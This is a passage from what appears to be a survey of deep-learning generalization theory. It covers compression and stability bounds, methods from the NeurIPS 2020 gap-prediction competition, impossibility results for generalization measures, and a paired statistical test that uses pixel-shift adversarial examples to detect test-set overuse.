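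Limiting the length of the weights does not give a useful uniform convergence bound for the linear classification example. The classifier trained on T fits S perfectly and has weights of the same length as the original, yet it gets almost every new example wrong. A classifier only has to get the sign of each label right, which it can do with a smaller margin when its signal weight is wrong, whereas a regression predictor has to match each label exactly and would need longer junk weights.

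*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2021) shows another limit, which applies to bounds that depend only on the trained predictor, the number of examples and δ. Under a mild condition, any such bound must sometimes stay above a constant while the true error approaches the best possible error. The bound in the regression example avoids this limit because it also uses the total variance of the junk coordinates, a property of the inputs.

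Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, studied networks whose hidden weights stay random. In one setting, the ordinary uniform convergence bound grows without limit, while the bound for interpolators remains informative. This result supports the proposal of Zhou and colleagues. All of these positive results concern linear models or networks in which only the last layer is trained.

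### Compressed networks

For deep networks trained in the usual way, the best-known non-vacuous bounds come from compression. Suppose one fixes a code for classifiers before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Giving each classifier a share of the risk δ that halves with every extra bit leads to a version of the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalization gap of every classifier with a code of b bits is at most

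√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, this bound is below 1 only if the code is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained has 1.65 million weights, which take up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits each, so it would have to be compressed by a factor of about 370. For a bound of 0.1, the code could be only about 1,400 bits long.

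Such bounds were at first barely informative for large problems. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues bounded the error of a compressed MobileNet, a small image network, at 96.5% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where random guessing has an error of 99.9%.

Language models have far more training data per weight. Lotfi and colleagues first computed non-vacuous bounds for small pretrained models, treating each document as one example. To get these bounds, they compressed the models so heavily that the models wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), they instead treated each *token*, a word or word fragment that the model predicts, as an example, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

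Rough arithmetic shows why counting tokens helps. At 2 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits. If there were 2 trillion independent tokens, the formula would give a gap of at most 0.16. But tokens in a text depend on those before them, so Lotfi and colleagues used a different inequality that allows for this. Their inequality bounds the average error on newly drawn next tokens after the passages in the training text, not the error on new documents.

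A compression bound applies to the compressed model. This is fine if people use that model, as they often do with language models whose weights have been rounded to save memory, but it is a problem if the bound is meant to explain why the original network generalizes. In the linear example with 1,000 training examples, dropping the noise weights gives a short code and a good bound. But any code for the original classifiers must typically use at least 2.9 bits per training example, because with a shorter code the formula would give a useful two-sided bound, which the theorem rules out.

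Nagarajan suggests using unlabelled data to extend a bound on the simple classifier's error to the original classifier. The original can err only where the simple classifier errs or where the two disagree, so its true error is at most the simple classifier's true error plus their rate of disagreement, which can be estimated without labels. With 10,000 new inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true rate of disagreement to 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95% confidence. In the linear example the two classifiers disagree on only about 0.004% of inputs, so this would give a useful bound for the original classifier.

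The theorem does not apply here, because the bound uses data that were not available in training. Nagarajan discusses in an imagined dialogue whether such a bound would still explain generalization. One speaker objects that it may be little more than an error measured on held-out data. The other replies that a network may generalize partly because the distribution has favourable properties that the training set does not reveal, in which case an explanation has to use information from outside it.

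The choice of code raises a different problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates it with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18. We know only that the function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. With arithmetic modulo 19, f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit. The first is one of the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second is one of the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A uniform convergence bound is the same for sets of equal size, so we can't use it to tell which set contains a good approximation to the true function.

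Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning requires a preference for functions with short programs, measured relative to the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do better than their ideal learner only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data. This gives a reason to prefer some codes over others, but no computer can run the ideal learner, and the theorem doesn't bound the error of any actual network. Their evidence that leading AI systems approximate the ideal learner is preliminary. They also consider it unclear whether uniform convergence explains the small generalization gaps of practical networks, citing the compression bounds as evidence for this and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem as evidence against it.

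### Algorithmic stability

Stability bounds do not need a set of classifiers. A training algorithm is *stable* if replacing one training example hardly changes the classifier's loss. Stability differs from input sensitivity, which concerns changes to the input of a fixed classifier. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the parity rule for bit strings is perfectly stable, although flipping any bit of an input changes the answer. Conversely, an algorithm that returns a classifier giving every input the label of the first training example is unstable, since replacing that example can change every prediction, although the classifier is insensitive to its input.

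The connection with the generalization gap follows from a symmetry. Replace training example i with a fresh one and train again. Example i is now new to the classifier, so the expected loss on it equals the expected true loss. Averaging over all examples gives

expected gap = average over i of E[loss on example i after replacing it − loss on example i when it was in the training set].

*Uniform stability* requires that replacing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most β. The expected gap is then at most β.

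In the linear example, the average in this formula is tiny. Removing an example from the training set lowers its label-signed output from about 36 to about 4, but the prediction is nearly always right both times. Uniform stability fails completely because it depends on the worst input, and the points of the bad dataset are among the worst inputs. If we negate a training example's noise, the classifier gets the altered input wrong, but a classifier trained without that example would normally get it right, so β is 1. The average version gives the right answer, but it is the generalization gap written in another way, so we still have to show that it is small.

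Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tries to obtain β from the course of training. Let Δₜ be the difference after t steps between two predictors trained on datasets that differ in one example. If each step satisfies

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ aₜΔₜ + bₜ,

one can add up the contributions of all steps to get a *certificate*, a limit on the final difference. Here aₜ is the factor by which a step can magnify an existing difference, and bₜ is the new difference caused by the replaced example. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.01 at every step, the certificate never exceeds 0.1. If a is 1.1, it reaches about 1,400 after 100 steps.

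Katende proves that a small certificate guarantees a small expected gap. He also argues that the certificate can't be small for some interpolators with nearly the best possible true error. His example is the kind of regression described above. But there the training error is 0 and the true error is 1, so the gap is 1 and no valid bound on it could be smaller. The linear classifier is a clearer case of good generalization without uniform stability, because its gap is close to zero.

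The experiments give little evidence that the certificate predicts differences in generalization. They all use synthetic linear regression with 256 examples and 512 weights. Raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.4 increased the certificate eightfold, from 0.0056 to 0.0448, but the test error rose only from 0.060443 to 0.060453. Shuffling the labels changed neither noticeably, which suggests the predictors had learned very little from the labels. The training error in the step-size runs was about 0.065, slightly above the label noise of 0.0625, so these predictors were far from interpolating. The certificate and the test error were both much larger with Adam, a common optimizer, but Katende had not tuned Adam's step size.

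When Katende replaced the example that most influenced the fit, by a standard measure, instead of a random one, the certificate and the measured difference between the predictors both fell by about half. The certificate therefore tracks how much one example matters, although in these experiments that gave almost no information about the test error.

### Following the gap during training

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, use an average form of stability instead. For each training example, they compare the loss on that example when the network trains with it and without it, and average the difference over all examples. If the expected true loss doesn't rise with more data, the expected training loss doesn't fall, and the gap isn't negative, this average lies between the expected gaps for n and n − 1 examples. It changes during training according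 to

rate of change of Δ = −cΔ + e,

where Δ is the average difference, e is the push from the omitted example and c is the rate at which the shared examples pull the two networks back together. The push equals the spread of the gradients of the individual examples, divided by n − 1. In an experiment with a network that sorted MNIST images into two classes, trained on 50,000 examples, both c and e fell as training went on, so the strongest push came at a time when the pull was also strong.

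A small example shows how much Yang and Chaudhari's method can improve on other bounds. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, which are equally likely and perpendicular. A trained predictor does badly on an input only if that input is missing from the training set, and the probability that one of the two is missing from n examples is 2^(1−n). The gap is therefore of order 2^(−n), which is about one in a million for 20 examples. Their method recovers this rate, while bounds based on weight norms shrink only like 1/√n and bounds based on information theory like 1/n.

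In the reported results, the calculation also agrees closely with the measured gap for several network designs and datasets. But it follows a particular training run, and measuring the difference directly requires training again without some of the examples. The calculation describes how the gap arises in that run but does not guarantee in advance that the gap will be small.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, track the network's outputs on training and test inputs. Training affects test outputs only by changing the weights, so a combination of training errors that produces no change in the weights throughout training has no effect on any test output. Litman and Guo call these combinations the *reservoir* and the remaining ones the *signal channel*. For squared loss and gradient flow, they prove that the change in the test outputs is an exact linear function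 of the change in the training outputs, even when the network's tangent kernel changes a lot. In their experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, and the predicted and actual changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991, with a relative error of 0.165.

This relationship alone does not limit the generalization gap. The theorem makes no assumption about the labels, so it also holds for a network that memorizes random labels. Computing the linear function requires the test inputs and the whole training path, so nobody can state it beforehand.

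Litman and Guo also explain benign overfitting by noise that stays in the reservoir. This explanation does not cover a network that fits every noisy label exactly, because the reservoir holds only errors that training has not removed. The noise that such a network fits must have gone through the signal channel. For that case, they argue that real patterns push the weights in a consistent direction, while the noise from small batches mostly cancels. Their bound on the remaining effect of label noise assumes that replacing training examples changes the gradient only slightly, which is again a form of stability.

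## Predicting the gap from a network and its training data

Unlike a generalization bound, which must hold for every classifier it covers, a prediction of the gap only has to be right often enough to be useful. A 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested how well entrants could predict generalization gaps from only the trained networks and their training data. Several of the best methods measured how a network responds to changes in its training images, so the results also show how well sensitivity works as a predictor.

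### The competition and its scores

Under the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), each entry was a program that received a trained network and its labelled training images and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. The program had no access to test images or the internet.

The competition had 550 networks in eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Networks in the same task shared a training dataset but differed in settings such as the number of layers, the batch size and the amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so their generalization gaps nearly equaled their test errors. Only Tasks 6 to 9, whose networks the entrants never saw, decided the winner.

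A simple way to score a ranking is the Kendall rank correlation, which Kim and colleagues used for the robust gap. Take four networks:

| Network | Generalization gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 1 |
| B | 10 points | 3 |
| C | 15 points | 2 |
| D | 20 points | 4 |

The measure orders five of the six pairs correctly and one, B and C, incorrectly, so the correlation is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67.

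The competition used a different score, based on *mutual information*, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are which network in a pair has the larger measure and which has the larger gap. If the measure orders a share a of the pairs correctly, and every pair counts in both directions, the mutual information as a fraction of its maximum is

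1 + a·log₂a + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a).

This is 0.35 for the four networks, 0 for a measure that is right half the time, and 1 for a measure that is always right. It is also 1 for a measure that is always wrong, because one could reverse its answers.

The *conditional* mutual information is the same calculation done within groups of networks that share certain settings, then averaged over the groups. The competition computed it for different choices of settings and kept the lowest result, so that a program couldn't score well just by tracking one of those settings. For example, if deeper networks tend to have smaller gaps, a program that only counts layers would order many pairs correctly. But it can't distinguish networks of the same depth, so it scores zero when the networks are grouped by depth, and its final score is therefore zero.

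Published tables usually multiply the score by 100. The winning entry averaged 22.9 on the four deciding tasks. For comparison, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) had computed a similar score for the true gap plus random noise, using a different set of networks. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points gave a score of 16, and noise of 5 points gave a score of 5.

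### Accuracy on altered training images

In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, the winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), multiplied two measurements. The first was how often the network misclassified the pixel-by-pixel average of two training images from the same class. The second was an index of how poorly the classes separate inside the network. The runners-up instead altered single training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colour saturation, and penalized networks that misclassified the altered images.

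Altered training images can substitute for new ones. The network has not fitted them, but their labels are known because the alteration should not change their class. The substitute is imperfect because, for example, the average of two frog photographs does not look like a photograph of a frog.

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, varied the strength of the alteration. They replaced a training image x with

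(1 − α)x + αx′,

where x′ is another training image, and increased α from 0 to 0.5. The *perturbation response curve* shows the network's accuracy at each value of α. Two networks can have the same accuracy at α = 0.5 even though one of them began to fail much earlier.

Their *Gi-score*, named after the Gini coefficient of income inequality, compares the curve with that of an ideal network that never makes a mistake. If s is the strength of the mixing, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and A(s) is the accuracy, their definition works out to

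Gi = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − s)(1 − A(s)) ds.

The factor 1 − s gives more weight to mistakes at weak mixing. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to 60%, the Gi-score is 0.13. If it instead drops to 60% at the slightest mixing and stays there, the score is 0.4.

When both images came from the same class, the Gi-score averaged 21.4 on the competition's scale across all eight tasks, the same as the winning entry. Accuracy at α = 0.5 alone averaged 17.5. Combining the two raised the average to 23.6, the best result of the many variants that Schiff and colleagues tried. The networks were public by then, so part of the small lead over the winning entry may be luck.

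Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The best combination scored 0.04 on Task 1, and the winning entry scored 0.00. Another combination reached 24.8 on Task 1 but only 1.6 on Task 4.

Schiff and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the images, the kind of perturbation used to measure average-case sensitivity, but mixing predicted the gap better. One likely reason is that noise spreads over all directions in input space, while mixing moves an image towards another real image.

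### Ordinary and constrained input margins

Entrants could also measure how far each training image lies from the decision boundary. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) compares several ways of measuring this distance on the competition's networks.

Let z be the score of the true class minus the score of another class, and let g be the gradient of z with respect to the input. A small step r changes z by about g·r. The most efficient step goes directly against the gradient and lowers z by ‖g‖ per unit of distance, so the distance to the boundary is approximately

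input margin ≈ z / ‖g‖,

using whichever other class gives the smallest value. This is an estimate of the adversarial distance, the size of the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the prediction.

Mouton and colleagues suspected that such perturbations exploit directions in which real images hardly vary. They therefore restricted the search to the first few *principal components* of the training images, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most. If the rows of a matrix P are these directions, the *constrained margin* is

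constrained margin ≈ z / ‖Pg‖.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, with z = 2 and g = (1, 10). The ordinary margin is 2/√101, or about 0.2, and the shortest path to the boundary runs almost entirely along the second coordinate. If the training data vary mainly along the first coordinate and P keeps only that coordinate, the constrained margin is 2.

The researchers kept between three and eight components, depending on the dataset, including only five of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They chose the number by finding the point after which more components explain little of the remaining variation. Because the formula treats the scores as linear, they applied it repeatedly, moving a quarter of the estimated distance each time and keeping every pixel within its valid range.

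The paper also measures *hidden margins*, which are distances to the boundary in the space of a hidden layer's outputs. The table gives the rank correlation between a network's average margin on its training images and its test accuracy. NiN stands for Network in Network, a compact convolutional design.

| Task | Networks and data | Input margin | Hidden margin (first layer) | Constrained margin |
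|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 2 | NiN, house numbers | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 4 | Convolutional with batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Same without batch normalization | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 6 | NiN, flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 7 | NiN, pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 8 | VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| 9 | NiN, CIFAR-10 with data augmentation | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
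| Average | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Ordinary input margins predicted generalization poorly. On Tasks 6 and 8, networks whose training images lay farther from the boundary even tended to be slightly less accurate. Imprecise measurement does not seem to be the cause, because margins found by a more careful search for the nearest boundary point predicted accuracy less well than those from the simple formula.

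Hidden margins did better on average, but the result depends on the choice of layer. On Task 4, the correlation was 0.80 for the first layer and 0.27 when Mouton and colleagues averaged over all layers. On Task 1, averaging raised it from 0.58 to 0.78. Constrained margins require no choice of layer because they are measured in the input space, which is the same for all networks in a task.

Constrained margins had an average competition score of 27.0 on the four tasks that decided the competition, compared with 22.9 for the winners and 24.2 for Schiff and colleagues' best combination. Mouton and colleagues developed the method without using those tasks.

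To check that the choice of directions matters, they repeated the measurement with later sets of ten components, such as components 100 to 109. The later the components, the less well the margin predicted the gap, and on Task 1 the correlation became negative. The decision boundary was also much closer along the middle components, roughly from the 100th to the 1,000th, than along the first few. An adversary can therefore reach it with the least change to an image by moving in directions that account for little of the variation in the training images.

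This result agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and that their success is not tied to test error. A network with a short adversarial distance may therefore still generalize well. Distance to the boundary is informative about the gap when the search follows directions in which real images differ. But a few principal components give only a crude, flat approximation of the manifold, and a long step along them may not produce a realistic image.

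Constrained margins failed on Task 5, doing worse than ordinary margins. The Task 5 networks differ from those in Task 4 only because they lack batch normalization. Using more components helped a little, but the correlation never exceeded about 0.4. Mouton and colleagues found no single setting that explained the failure.

Comparing margins between shallow and deep networks can also be misleading. In Task 1, margin tracked accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the same margin corresponded to a different accuracy in each group. The same pattern appeared in four other tasks to varying degrees.

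### Averages that hide failures

Two large comparisons of generalization measures found similar problems. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three possible values each. In this collection, a measure that reflected only depth would have a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap. They therefore also computed the correlation within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure would score 0.11 by this method.

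The table shows some of their results. *Sharpness* measures how easily a worst-case change to the weights raises the training error. The *path norm* combines the sizes of the weights along every path from input to output. A useful measure should have positive correlations throughout.

| Measure | When only dropout varies | When only depth varies | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse output margin | −0.59 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
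| Sharpness | −0.36 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.43 |

Sharpness had one of the better averages, but it ranked about two thirds of the pairs in the wrong order when only dropout changed. The bound based on spectral norms was wrong for every setting, but it had the highest conditional mutual information among the norm-based measures that Jiang and colleagues compared, because that score does not depend on the direction of a relationship.

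Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that even an average over controlled comparisons is too lenient a test. A theory that explains generalization should predict the effect of each change, so they looked for the change whose effect each measure predicted worst.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. Each comparison was between two configurations that differed in one respect, such as three layers versus four. They trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison, and counted how often a measure was wrong about which network in a pair had the larger gap. They ignored differences in the gap too small to distinguish from chance.

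Each of the 24 measures tested ranked every pair wrongly in at least one comparison. One measure based on a PAC-Bayes bound correctly predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, although some norm-based bounds grew with more data, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found. Changes in width were hard to test because they affected the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after removing the noise.

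Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh, since one failure among thousands of comparisons is enough to reject it. Dziugaite and colleagues use the worst case as a starting point for finding out where a measure works, and they also report how it does on the best 90% of comparisons. Their 24 measures did not include constrained margins, but the trouble with depth in Task 1 is the same type of failure.

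Most of this evidence comes from small convolutional networks. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) covers only networks of 2 to 12 layers and small images, and leaves out ResNets because of the computation they require. High correlations in the competition are therefore weak evidence about transformers or networks trained on large images.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested several measures on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and found that many were fragile. In one experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the path norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as they grew. Although the test error barely changed, switching the optimizer to Adam at the same learning rate reduced the norm to around 0.1 and removed the steady trend, and cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000.

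Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis proved that changing the training schedule of such a network can make its weights grow enormously while its outputs stay the same at every step. Any measure based on the size of the weights then grows too, although the gap is unchanged. Input margins and perturbation response curves stay the same, because they depend only on the network's outputs. A different optimizer can still change them if it leads to a different function.

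### A limit for measures based on training data

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that some failures are unavoidable for any measure that uses only the training set and the trained classifier. The main idea fits in an example with 100,000 images, each of which gets one of two labels by coin toss. The training set consists of 50,000 random draws, so at least half of the images remain unseen. Consider two algorithms:

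- **A lucky algorithm** ignores the training data and always returns the same classifier, which happens to match the coin tosses on all 100,000 images. Its true error is zero.
- **A memorizing algorithm** returns a randomly chosen classifier that fits the training labels. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its true error is at least about 25%.

In both cases, an observer sees random training labels and a classifier that fits them and looks random everywhere else. The observer cannot tell from these which algorithm produced the classifier. A measure must therefore give the same estimate of the gap in both cases, and that estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

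The general theorem applies when the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, as it typically is for large networks. In that case, no measure can estimate the true error to within about one eighth for all algorithms and all data distributions. These failures affect a large share of the possible combinations of algorithm and distribution.

Knowing the algorithm would be enough to predict the gap in the example, because the training error of a classifier that ignores the data is a good estimate of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that it is not always enough. If an algorithm learns some kinds of rules well from limited data, there are other distributions on which nobody can reliably tell whether it has succeeded.

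Parity rules, which output whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s, illustrate the problem. Suppose an algorithm favours certain parity rules and returns one of them whenever it fits the training data. With fewer examples than bits, a rule it does not favour may fit the same data. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the returned rule has a true error of 0 if it generated the labels and 50% if another parity rule did. It may be impossible to tell which from the training data.

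The theorem does not rule out good predictions for photographs, whose labels are not coin tosses. But a measure can succeed only with some assumption about the data or the algorithm. Constrained margins, for example, rely on the assumption that the directions in which images vary most are relevant to their class. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly, and acknowledge that other researchers may not consider accuracy across all distributions an important goal. Labelled test images avoid the limit, but unlabelled images alone are not enough. In the coin-toss example, they would not reveal which of the two algorithms produced the classifier.

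### From a ranking to an error rate

A measure can rank networks perfectly without estimating any network's error rate. Cubing every margin would leave the rank correlation and the competition score unchanged, so a high score on either doesn't show that the measure's values correspond to particular error rates. A ranking is enough to choose the best of several candidates, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough to use.

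Dziugaite and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. To predict the gap of a single network, they fit a straight line relating the measure to the gap. Fitting the line requires networks whose test error is already known, and therefore labelled test data. The new network must also resemble those used for the fit. In Task 1, a line fitted to the networks with two convolutional layers would give the wrong accuracy for those with six, even though the overall rank correlation was 0.80.

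Conversely, a measure can estimate error rates without being able to rank networks of the same design. Zhang and Louis examined a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the measured error and was higher for the harder datasets. But it depends only on the architecture and the training data, so it gives the same value for two networks that differ only in their optimizer or learning rate.

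## Using adversarial examples to detect an overused test set

Researchers normally estimate a network's error rate from labelled test images. The estimate is reliable only if nobody used those images to choose the network. Popular benchmarks rarely meet this condition, because researchers have compared many networks on the same images and published the best ones. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) proposes a statistical test of whether a network depends on its test set.

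### How reuse biases the test error

Suppose the labels of 10,000 test images are chosen between two classes by coin toss, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. Someone who tries 1,000 random classifiers and keeps the best will typically see a test error of about 48.4%. They can get a much lower test error by reversing the answers of every classifier that was right on less than half of the test images, then letting all 1,000 vote on each image. Each classifier now has a tiny advantage on these particular images, and the vote combines those advantages into a test error of about 40%, although its true error is still 50%.

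Arora and Zhang (2021) explain in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that if researchers design t classifiers before testing any of them on N examples, the largest difference between test and true error grows like √(ln t/N). If each design can depend on earlier results, the difference can grow like √(t/N), so the test set could become useless once t exceeds N.

Ordinary tuning seems to do much less damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 networks and chose settings such as the learning rate either on separate validation data or directly on the test set. Tuning on the test set raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points and did not change the ranking of the eight designs. In 48% of the runs, the two methods gave the same accuracy, nearly always because they had picked the same network. On MRPC, a much smaller dataset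 of sentence pairs, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. But each search tried only 30 random settings, so the experiment does not measure the effect of years of reuse by many research groups.

This resilience has several possible explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between networks, since a thousand networks that make mostly the same mistakes amount to far fewer independent attempts. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), having many classes also makes a test set harder to overfit.

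The amount of feedback also affects how large the test set must be. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers leaderboards that report the best score so far under any weighting of several criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

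### Why a new test set may be harder

The obvious way to check for overuse is to collect new test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

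Such a drop can come from adaptation to the old test set, from a difference between the two distributions, or from chance. The new test sets were large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. To distinguish the other two, Recht and colleagues compared many networks. If later networks had adapted more to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, the gains grew. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was approximately

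new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points.

Networks with 90% accuracy on the old test set had about 79% on the new one, while those with 95% had about 88%. For ImageNet, the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy was 1.11. The ranking of the networks also hardly changed, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder.

The choice of images had a large effect on accuracy. For ImageNet, crowd workers judged whether each candidate photograph showed its supposed class, and the share who said it did is the photograph's *selection frequency*. When Recht and colleagues matched the selection frequencies of the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they took the candidates with the highest frequencies, it was 2.1 points higher.

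Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new images can be harder even when their measured selection frequencies match those of the original images, because a frequency based on about ten workers is noisy. Suppose workers select an easy image 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, and that 80% of the original images are easy but only 20% of the new candidates are. If seven of ten workers select an image, the probability that it is easy is 66% if it comes from the original set and 11% if it is a new candidate. A new image is therefore probably harder than an original one with the same measured frequency. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

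Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation could still have lowered every network's accuracy on new images by about the same amount. Detecting this would require a fresh sample from the original distribution, which ImageNet lacks. Arora and Zhang cite a study of a hundred Kaggle competitions that did have such samples. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### Conditions on the adversarial examples

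Werpachowski and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the original test images. They change each image x into g(x), where the *adversarial generator* g looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong. They require the following:

- **The true class stays the same.** A shifted photograph of a weighing scale still shows a weighing scale.
- **Misclassified images stay where they are.** If the classifier already gets x wrong, then g(x) = x.
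- **For images, the probability density stays the same.** The data distribution must make g(x) as likely as x.

The first two conditions define the generator, and the third makes the correction below computable for photographs. Ordinary adversarial examples would usually violate the third condition, because they tend to leave the data manifold. Werpachowski and colleagues instead shift each photograph by a few pixels. This is a weak attack, but a slightly shifted photograph should be about as likely as the original unless someone has centred the images.

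### The weighted error estimate

Even if each change preserves density, g can change the distribution, since it may turn several images into the same one. It also makes images more likely to be misclassified, so the error rate on the altered images is too high. The estimate corrects for this by weighting each mistake.

Let P(x) be the probability of drawing image x, and P_g(x) the probability of ending up with x after drawing an image and applying g. For every misclassified x, the weight is

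h(x) = P(x) / P_g(x).

The *importance-weighted estimate* is the sum of the weights of all mistakes on the altered test images, divided by the number of test images. If the classifier is independent of the test set, its expected value is

Σ P_g(x)·h(x) = Σ P(x) = true error,

where both sums run over the misclassified images. The ordinary test error has the same expected value, so neither estimate is biased. If someone chose the classifier because it did well on these particular images, they are no longer typical draws for that classifier, and the two estimates can differ.

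A weight cannot exceed 1, because g leaves misclassified images unchanged and can only add probability to them. The variance of the weighted estimate is therefore no higher than that of the ordinary test error. If the true error is 10% and every mistake has a weight of ½, the variance per image is 0.04 for the weighted estimate and 0.09 for the ordinary test error.

For shifted photographs, the weight is easy to compute. Suppose g turns n neighbouring images into the misclassified image x, which itself stays in place. All n + 1 images are equally likely, so P_g(x) = (1 + n)P(x) and

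h(x) = 1/(1 + n).

For example, suppose there are five equally likely photographs of dogs, A to E. A and C are each one pixel away from B, and the classifier is wrong only on B, so its true error is 20%. The generator turns A and C into B and leaves the others alone, which raises B's probability to 60%. B's weight is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, so the weighted error is a third of 60%, which equals the true error of 20%.

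Suppose someone chose this classifier because it had zero error on a test set containing A, C, D and E. The generator turns A and C into B, which gives a weighted error estimate of (1/3 + 1/3)/4, or about 17%. The difference suggests that the test error is too low, although with only four images it could easily be due to chance.

The weights also prevent adversarial sensitivity from being mistaken for overfitting. Without them, the classifier's 60% error after the attack would look like overfitting even on a fresh sample. A classifier that is sensitive to adversarial examples still passes the weighted test as long as it is independent of the test images.

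### The paired test

For each test image, let Tᵢ be the weighted mistake after the change minus the mistake before it. Tᵢ is zero if the classifier is right both times. It is 1/(1 + n) if the attack turns a correct answer into a mistake, and 1/(1 + n) − 1 if the classifier was wrong from the start. Under independence, the expected average of the Tᵢ is zero. Werpachowski and colleagues reject independence if the size of this average exceeds

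√( 2σ² ln(3/δ)/m ) + 3U ln(3/δ)/m,

where m is the number of test images, σ² is the variance of the Tᵢ, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. U is the range of possible values, which is 3/2 for the shifts. The smallest δ at which the test rejects is the p-value, and the confidence level is 1 − p.

Comparing the two results image by image makes the test more sensitive than comparing two separate confidence intervals, but the threshold is still considerable. If σ is 0.3 and the test set has 50,000 images, the average difference has to exceed 0.42 percentage points for the test to reject with 95% confidence.

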